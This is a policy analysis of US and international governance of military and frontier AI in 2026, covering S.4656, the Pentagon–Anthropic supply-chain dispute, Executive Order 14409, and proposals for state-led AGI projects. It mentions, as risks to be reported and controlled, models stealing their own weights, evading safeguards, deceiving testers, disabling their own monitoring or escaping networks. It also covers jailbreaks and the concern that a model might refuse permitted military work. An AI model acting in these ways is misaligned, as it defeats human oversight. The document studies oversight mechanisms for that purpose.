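Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026, would go further. It would set rules for "high-consequence" AI, which includes support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's networks. It would cover both the targeting model and the hacking agent that Directive 3000.09 omits.

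An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman would have to approve each application in writing before operational deployment. The department would first have to test it, document how it might fail, write procedures for shutting it down and arrange continuous monitoring. The secretary would have to notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before first deploying a new category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, the secretary could instead notify them up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation. This exception would not waive the approval requirement.

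S. 4656 would also require companies that supply frontier models to tell the Pentagon if a model tried to steal its own weights, evaded safeguards, deceived people or acted autonomously without authority. The deadline would be 72 hours for theft or attempted theft of weights and seven days for concerning behaviour. The secretary would then have seven days to inform the committees, and would have to do the same when the department discovered an incident itself. Neither the state laws nor the Kill Switch Act requires the Pentagon to report incidents it discovers on its own networks.

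The bill has loopholes. It applies only to frontier models that the secretary designates, so the secretary decides which suppliers must report. Worrying behaviour that a company has already disclosed to the department does not count as a new incident, even if it gets worse in the field, unless a lawyer could argue that the worse version is new. The bill also covers only the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency but not the CIA or the Energy Department's weapons laboratories.

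### The defence authorization bill

Neither bill is likely to pass on its own, and both senators hoped to include theirs in the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*) that she expected her text to be in the Senate Armed Services Committee's base version. The version the committee finished on 10 June instead largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, as Liang reports, although the Republican majority accepted it.

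The Senate text would put the 2023 review process for autonomous weapons into law. It would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, to switch safely to manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

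The most useful provision for addressing loss of control is a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Researchers could search it for patterns across projects that no single team would see. The text would also make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for checking that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

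The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It requires the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but doesn't prescribe how to resolve them. The two chambers were still negotiating a final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers that month and that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. Supporters of the Senate text will therefore probably have another chance if negotiators drop it.

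### The military's case for internal rules

The Pentagon argues that it already follows the limits Slotkin wants. During the dispute with Anthropic, its spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Newswav. If so, a statute would change little for the department. Its officials can fairly reply that even a redundant law creates work and uncertainty, because lawyers would have to decide whether each new system met a definition Congress wrote years earlier.

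That reply has some force because AI changes fast and a directive is easier to correct than a statute. Slotkin's bill would tie most AI in autonomous weapons to a directive that predates today's AI agents, so the department could need an act of Congress to depart from an outdated requirement. Annual reviews under NSPM-11 could improve the rules much sooner.

Military staff also know things that outsiders don't, such as how an adversary jams a sensor or how a tired crew reacts to an alarm. They have a strong reason to want weapons that work, because their own troops are nearby when weapons fail. The department tested weapons and reviewed their legality long before anyone proposed a law on AI. Commanders are accountable for what their units do.

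The argument is strongest for visible failures. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle will alarm the unit that launched it, which will want it fixed. A model that hides a problem gives its users no such warning, and a commander who needs it for a current operation has a reason not to look too closely. The GAO's findings on monitoring and staffing also suggest that the department's good intentions do not always reach the teams that build the systems.

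The department could keep changing its technical standards and still tell cleared members of the Armed Services Committees about incidents and waivers of those standards. The committees already receive classified briefings on weapons and operations, and the 15-day notice in S. 4656 has an exception for emergencies. The department's strongest objection would be that frequent reports to Congress could make program managers too cautious to record near misses. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping incident reports separate from decisions about promotions and budgets.

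## The US government as customer, tester and sanctioner of AI companies in 2026

The Pentagon's rules leave much of its AI to the judgement of its own officials, so the terms on which companies supply their models matter more. In 2026 a dispute over such terms led the government to blacklist Anthropic, a leading American developer. Within months the government was also testing new models before their release and had restricted access to two of them.

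### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

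Anthropic considered those two uses unsafe. The Pentagon held that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

The Pentagon reasonably argues that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither controls a company's usage policy, and that no commander wants software that blocks an order in the middle of an operation. Anthropic argues that it knows better than its customers how its model fails, and that companies do not normally have to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. In disagreements like this, the customer usually buys elsewhere.

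Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, on 27 February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a "supply-chain risk". The government uses this label to exclude suppliers that might expose it to spying or sabotage, and had historically reserved it for foreign adversaries. The designation threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other defence suppliers.

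The department sent formal notice on 4 March, cancelled its contracts and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the court that the department had also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, although any organisation that had built a model into its work would need time to replace it.

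The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of military AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

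### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. This set off the process that led to Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme for access to new models.

Officials first had to develop classified benchmarks of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer that joins the scheme can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such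 as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get access before the public does.

The benchmarks measure hacking skill, not whether a model hides its actions or resists correction. Hacking skill is related to these risks, because a model that can break into other people's computers is better equipped to escape from its own. But a model with average hacking skill that habitually deceives its testers could stay below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. It also warns that the voluntary design will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

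The NSA is probably the best-qualified judge of whether a model can hack, since it protects classified networks and breaks into foreign ones. It is also likely to want such a model for its own work. The order does not ban the government from using the preview copy in live operations, but it makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements, including requirements on use, so a developer could ask for such a ban.

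Another weakness is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch the agency's errors. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres have the advantage of taking no money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, they work under contract to the Pentagon, so they would be better placed to correct a mistake about a company than to challenge their sponsor.

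The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic on 3 June, the day after Trump invited companies to share their models (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

### The export controls of 12 June

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a statutory power to much the same effect.

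Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular product now needs an export licence. In Schneider's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says the letter restricted access to the model from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the country.

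Anthropic took the model offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Its models were unavailable for nearly three weeks. The trigger was apparently a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the administration by phone. McGuire cautioned that some details of the letter were not yet public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

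The letter's effect was close to that of a shutdown order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, but Commerce did not have to find that an incident had occurred or report to Congress. As McGuire describes the letter, it also would not have stopped an American agency from using the model if its staff were citizens working in the United States. Keeping the model from foreigners makes sense if the danger is a foreign hacker with a jailbreak, but the model itself could just as easily begin an escape on an American government network.

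### Approval without published rules

On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a general launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve, according to PYMNTS.

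In early August, the administration finished the framework the order required but did not publish it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In an October article for Lawfare, a legal publication, Conner wrote that open questions still included which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

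The first of those questions is especially important for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so testing it beforehand is the last chance to stop it. If the framework exempts American open-weight models, an agency could download and adapt one that no tester had examined. There are reasonable arguments for an exemption, because open models let outside researchers look for faults and give small firms an alternative to the big suppliers. But outsiders cannot judge whether those arguments are good enough without seeing the framework's text.

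### Two statutes, two rulings

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She held that the designation under the military procurement statute was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. An internal department memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level, and the company had received no notice or chance to respond.

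The government had argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into its technology after delivery. Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems. This finding helped Anthropic in court. A company that cannot reach its model on a classified network can't sabotage it, but it also can't check whether the customer is keeping to the contract.

Lin noted that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her order therefore did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits.

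On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and contractually permitted. The majority relied partly on the company's own statement that it builds restrictions into the model, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive. It therefore said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

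Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier does not become a supply-chain risk under the statute through "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (AP, 2026).

Her reading seems closer to the usual meaning of sabotage, which involves concealment. The majority has a practical argument, though, because a refusal in combat could do the same damage whether or not the supplier had announced it. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If announced refusals can justify a designation, a company has a reason to remove safeguards from its military version, including some that might also keep the model within its instructions.

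The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, though the ruling does not cover the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Former officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

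On 18 November the administration told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

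### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord on the companies' own safety controls. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor and report to their boards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

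Trump announced the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after the task force was created, around the start of February 2027. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority the role carried, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

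On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law among the task force's targets, but does not list misconduct by federal agencies.

### Officials with several jobs

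Michael's posts at the Pentagon and on the task force are the clearest case of overlap. He promotes the military's use of commercial models and helps decide how the government should hold their makers to account. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate".

Other officials also have overlapping roles. Hegseth runs the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, the agency that judges new models, and he chose to blacklist a supplier. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that use these models. Ferguson's commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI, whose products the Pentagon buys.

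There is a case for having one department act as customer, tester and sanctioner. Few people in government understand frontier models, and officials who use them every day will notice faults that a separate regulator might miss. A customer can also demand information that a regulator would need a statute to obtain. Splitting the jobs between departments would add only limited independence, because every department head answers to the same president.

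The arrangement still gives developers reason to disclose as little as they can. If a developer finds during the 30-day preview that its model sometimes disables its own monitoring, telling the government would be safest for everyone else. But officials could then delay the release, restrict exports or drop the company as a supplier, under criteria that nobody outside the scheme has seen. The government has a similar reason to withhold information if its testers find a serious flaw in a model the Pentagon relies on, because publishing the finding would expose a weakness in its own operations.

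### The administration's defence and its critics

The administration says Executive Order 14409 strengthens cybersecurity, protects critical infrastructure and keeps the United States ahead in AI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Kupor denies that the government simply trusts the industry. He told CNBC in October that the task force is considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He argued against a general slowdown, saying rivals would continue regardless.

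According to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*, Michael would rather enforce existing laws after something goes wrong than regulate products before release. He also opposes government ownership of AI companies. In November he warned that Congress might pass a law that "could kill the industry" if the administration offered no framework, according to The Straits Times. It is unclear whether the task force has published the list of applicable laws that he promised at the same event.

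His preference for acting after the fact is hard to reconcile with the summer's events. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch because of what someone might do with it, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 before any harm had occurred. Both steps may have been wise, but they were the kind of advance control that the administration says it rejects.

Cato objects that the rules bind only companies, which face a growing list of commitments. No statute or published threshold sets out when the executive may pull a model from the market, and companies have no right of appeal. Cato fears that a president could punish a company for speech by calling its model dangerous. The criticism is mostly right, but companies can sometimes challenge the government in court. Anthropic obtained judicial review of both designations and won one of the cases. Export controls are harder to challenge because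 the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for contesting agency action.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Adam Conner wrote both this critique and the Lawfare article, so the two are not independent. The agreement between his think tank and Cato is more telling because they rarely take the same side on regulation.

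Most of these critics worry about the government abusing its power over private companies. They say less about how it would use the models it keeps for itself.

### Whether any of the measures binds the government

| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on the government's own use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | Removes one supplier and sets no standard for the others |
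| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, and companies that volunteer | Agencies must strengthen their cyber defences, but need not test the models they run |
| Export controls of June | Anthropic | No reported limit on American staff working in the United States |
| White House accord | Six companies | None |

Executive Order 14409 told the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems to prioritise the defence of their networks within 30 days. This could help with loss of control, since a rogue model would have more trouble moving through a well-defended network. But the instruction concerns attackers, and officials could follow it without checking whether their own AI agents hide what they do. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

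The preview scheme might protect the government indirectly, because NSA testers who find a dangerous ability in a company's model can warn the agencies that plan to use it. But agencies often adapt a model after delivery by training it on their own data or connecting it to their own tools, and the order does not require anyone to test the adapted version.

### Whether a supplier's terms can replace law

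Of the year's constraints, only the suppliers' own contract terms directly limited what the military could do with a model. OpenAI signed a contract to supply classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. In July it published the limits it sets for its national-security contracts. Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, now leads its work on them, Broadband Breakfast reported. Her experience should help the company write terms that military lawyers and commanders can follow, though some critics will question her independence from the Pentagon.

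Publishing limits helps because outsiders will notice if the company later weakens them. Anthropic's two limits also became public, but mainly through the dispute. A published limit binds only the company that wrote it. To restrict the Pentagon, the company must put the limit into a contract and be prepared to enforce it. In its January strategy, however, the Pentagon told officials to insist on "any lawful use", so any limit they accept in a new contract may do little more than repeat the law.

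American law restricts wiretapping far more tightly than buying location records from a data broker, so a ban on unlawful surveillance could still let an agency use AI to analyze purchased records of millions of people. A supplier that wants to prevent this needs a limit stricter than the law, and the Pentagon refused to accept such a limit from Anthropic.

Suppliers' terms have some advantages over statutes. A company can revise them within weeks as its models change, and it can train the model to refuse a forbidden use. Because these refusals are trained into the weights, they remain in place on a classified network that the company cannot access. But they are not very dependable, since users find jailbreaks and an agency with its own copy of the weights could train the refusals away. The September ruling also makes refusals a commercial risk.

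The terms also depend on the vendor. If one company refuses a use, the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, as it did in February, or run an open-weight model without a supplier monitoring it. The parties can rewrite a contract in private, and a citizen harmed by a breach normally cannot sue to enforce it. The Pentagon's complaint about private vendors deciding military policy has some merit, and it is a good argument for having Congress decide instead, as it would through Slotkin's bill.

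Anthropic's two limits would have done little about loss of control even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have prevented one dangerous use of an unreliable model, but neither limit would have required the department to monitor Claude for signs of misalignment or report them to Anthropic. A company could write these duties into its contracts. The Pentagon would accept them more easily than a ban, because they would not prevent any operation. But each supplier would have to negotiate them separately, and only a law could guarantee that the problems were reported to Congress too.

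The new Congress is more likely than the last to pass such a law. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of large bipartisan majorities for protecting whistleblowers and for reporting AI incidents to Congress. Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

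## Proposals for a state-led AGI project

Governments have so far mostly bought and tested models that companies trained. Several writers, and one commission that advises Congress, want a government to build AGI itself or to direct the companies that do. The government would then be a developer as well as a customer, and someone would have to decide which rules for developers applied to it. Most of these proposals cover in detail how to keep the technology from spies and rivals, but contain far less about who could stop the project.

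The US government has not publicly announced a programme to build AGI, though its new terminology makes this less clear. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that federal agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's main AI office has become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts have urged it to publish as much about its work as its predecessor did, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The new name is no evidence that the office is trying to build a superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

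### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The usual model for a state-led AGI project is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a successor in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government could form a joint venture with the AI laboratories and the big cloud providers, or hire them as it hires Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without needing to nationalise them outright. The laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He leaves open who would own the models. The government would keep the military uses for itself, and companies could develop civilian products once the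 world had stabilised. Other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dual-use systems.

He proposes no licence, test or halt rule for the project itself, because he doubts that regulation could keep up with AI that improves itself within months. In his main example, safety measurements look ambiguous just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model. The project's leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, and he offers them no rule for deciding. He relies on existing checks on the government, including courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He also suggests Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president.

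The institutions that would check a state-led AGI project work slowly and need information. The Senate would question an official before the project had trained a model, and a court can act only if someone brings a case. Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function, and he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority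 for supplies. The companies would probably keep their models under such contracts. The recommendation neither forbids others to build AGI nor attaches safety conditions to the money. Congress could add conditions when it voted the funds, but officials assigned to win a race would have reason to resist them.

### The Genesis Mission

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), Trump's order of 24 November 2025, describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but does not mention AGI. The Energy Department is to combine federal scientific data with the supercomputers of its national laboratories, train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It must also review which laboratories could run experiments and manufacturing under AI direction.

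On 22 July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD committed a combined total of more than $1 billion, iXBT reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026).

The order requires the energy secretary to write policies on who owns models and inventions. Outside developers face no new restrictions. Collaborators must pass vetting and follow rules on classification, cybersecurity and export control. These requirements protect the platform from people, but the order contains no safeguard against the platform's own agents. It also requires no licence or outside safety test and sets no rule for halting a model. Huxiu describes a selection process similar to venture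 capital, in which weak projects are dropped after short cycles. The mission can therefore end a project for poor results, but it has no published procedure for ending one because its model is dangerous.

Each year the secretary must report to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director, on the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. The order does not require the secretary to publish the report or include safety incidents in it.

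The closest thing to a safety test comes from National Compute, a platform that will give researchers computing power. According to iXBT, it is launching a service in which an AI agent called Marshall tests advanced models before government bodies adopt them. Each agency gets its own confidential criteria, which sensibly prevents developers from training a model to pass. But the AI laboratories still decide whether to deploy, so a bad result would not stop them.

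The Genesis Mission is a science programme, and most of its models will probably be too small or specialised to escape human control. But its computing platform is meant to support large-scale training. If a national laboratory used it to train a frontier model, the state laws and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would hardly apply to that model.

### Buying the companies instead

A government could also obtain AGI by acquiring its developers. According to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026), Trump agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026 that partial government ownership might be worth considering. TIME later asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might". CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, which relays the interview, adds that OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 per cent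 share and that Anthropic had held no such talks. The likely model is the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel, which gave it about 9.9 per cent of the common stock but no board seat.

A passive stake of that size would not change the companies' legal duties. It would give the government a financial interest in firms whose models it tests and can keep off the market.

Full nationalisation would change much more. Ackerman (2026) argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. But unless Congress passed new rules at the same time, nationalisation would free a laboratory from most of the safety duties it has now or might soon have. Like the Energy Department's laboratories, one that the federal government owned and ran would be largely beyond the reach of the state laws and, if it stopped selling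 its models, of the Kill Switch Act.

Adam Thierer, the critic of the Kill Switch Act, objects to public ownership on other grounds. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every revolution in information technology brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security, and that AI is only the latest case.

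### MAGIC, the exclusive consortium

The most restrictive proposal is an international treaty, set out by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The treaty would create one highly secure facility, perhaps in a country like Singapore, and make it the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a computing threshold. The suggested threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed it by most outside estimates. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

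The ban makes no exception for armies or intelligence services, so on paper MAGIC would close the national-security exemption for everyone except itself. Enforcement would be harder, because governments would start by ordering cloud providers to block large training runs, which would not affect a defence ministry with its own supercomputer. The plan adds export controls on advanced chips and a directory of who holds them, but each government would have to list its own military's chips honestly. The paper leaves it to the member states to verify one another.

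MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as existing ones, and would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so this rule, read literally, could keep the consortium at its first stage for years.

The proposal is weakest on who would judge the proof. Hausenloy and colleagues mention "a monitoring agency" that would make sure developers follow the best safety techniques, but do not explain whether it would monitor MAGIC itself or the developers below the threshold. They add that an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could complement the consortium. They also do not specify who would own the models, only that members would share the benefits, starting with scientific advances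 in fields such as medicine.

Member governments would struggle to check MAGIC's work. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states, because a technique that makes small models safer might also make large ones more powerful. Its scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements and could go to prison for breaking them. The agreements would help keep dangerous methods secret, but a scientist who thought the management had accepted a bad proof could not safely tell her own government.

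*Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. The consortium would then hold a monopoly and help to police it, so any accusation of cheating would come from the body with the most to lose from a competitor. The paper presents MAGIC as a means of "democratic oversight", but a treaty would have to put that into practice through votes, inspections and rights to information.

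### "CERN for AI" and Europe's public laboratories

Many politicians and scientists who want a shared public laboratory call it a "CERN for AI", after the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. Hausenloy and colleagues also cite CERN, because it controls access to the world's largest particle accelerator. But CERN cannot forbid others to do physics, and its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A laboratory that copied CERN closely would therefore be open, whereas MAGIC would be secret.

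Seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, which resembles a state-led AGI project, in Paris on 2 December 2026. The founders are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. A consortium of states would own a non-profit laboratory, which would hire the researchers and choose the projects. Private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The laboratory will study models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, and it should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Nobody has described it as an AGI project, and it takes no rights away from other developers.

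The project could still build powerful models. The seven countries are considering providing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year. If each processor averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is plausible for a high-end chip of 2022, this would total about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. A tenth of that, used to train a single model, would exceed the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes a model is among the most capable.

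Whether the Act's duties would then apply depends on how the laboratory releases its models. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. A non-profit laboratory that published other models for free might argue that it was not supplying them commercially, and so had not triggered the Act's duties for models. The founders have not yet settled the licences for models and their weights. They could remove the doubt by writing the Act's duties into the laboratory's statutes.

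The EU attached this kind of condition to another project in 2026. On 19 June, AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* reports, the European Commission gave EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year to build an open model in all 24 official languages. The consortium had to commit to complying with the AI Act. A company selling such a model in the EU would also have to comply, so AI Central is mistaken to count this among the obligations that private developers escape. The condition means that the funder, as well as the regulator, can hold the consortium to its promise.

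### A board that can refuse

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the fullest answer to who would regulate a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make a centralised project safer. She explains in a footnote how centralisation might happen. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services, so he might claim the computing power that frontier training needs and leave other developers without it. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

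Her main safeguard is a civilian-led board of technical experts, which Congress would give legal power to approve or reject the project's key decisions. The board would vote before a training run began, after the main phase of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got new access to systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for its next use. Approval would require more than a simple majority.

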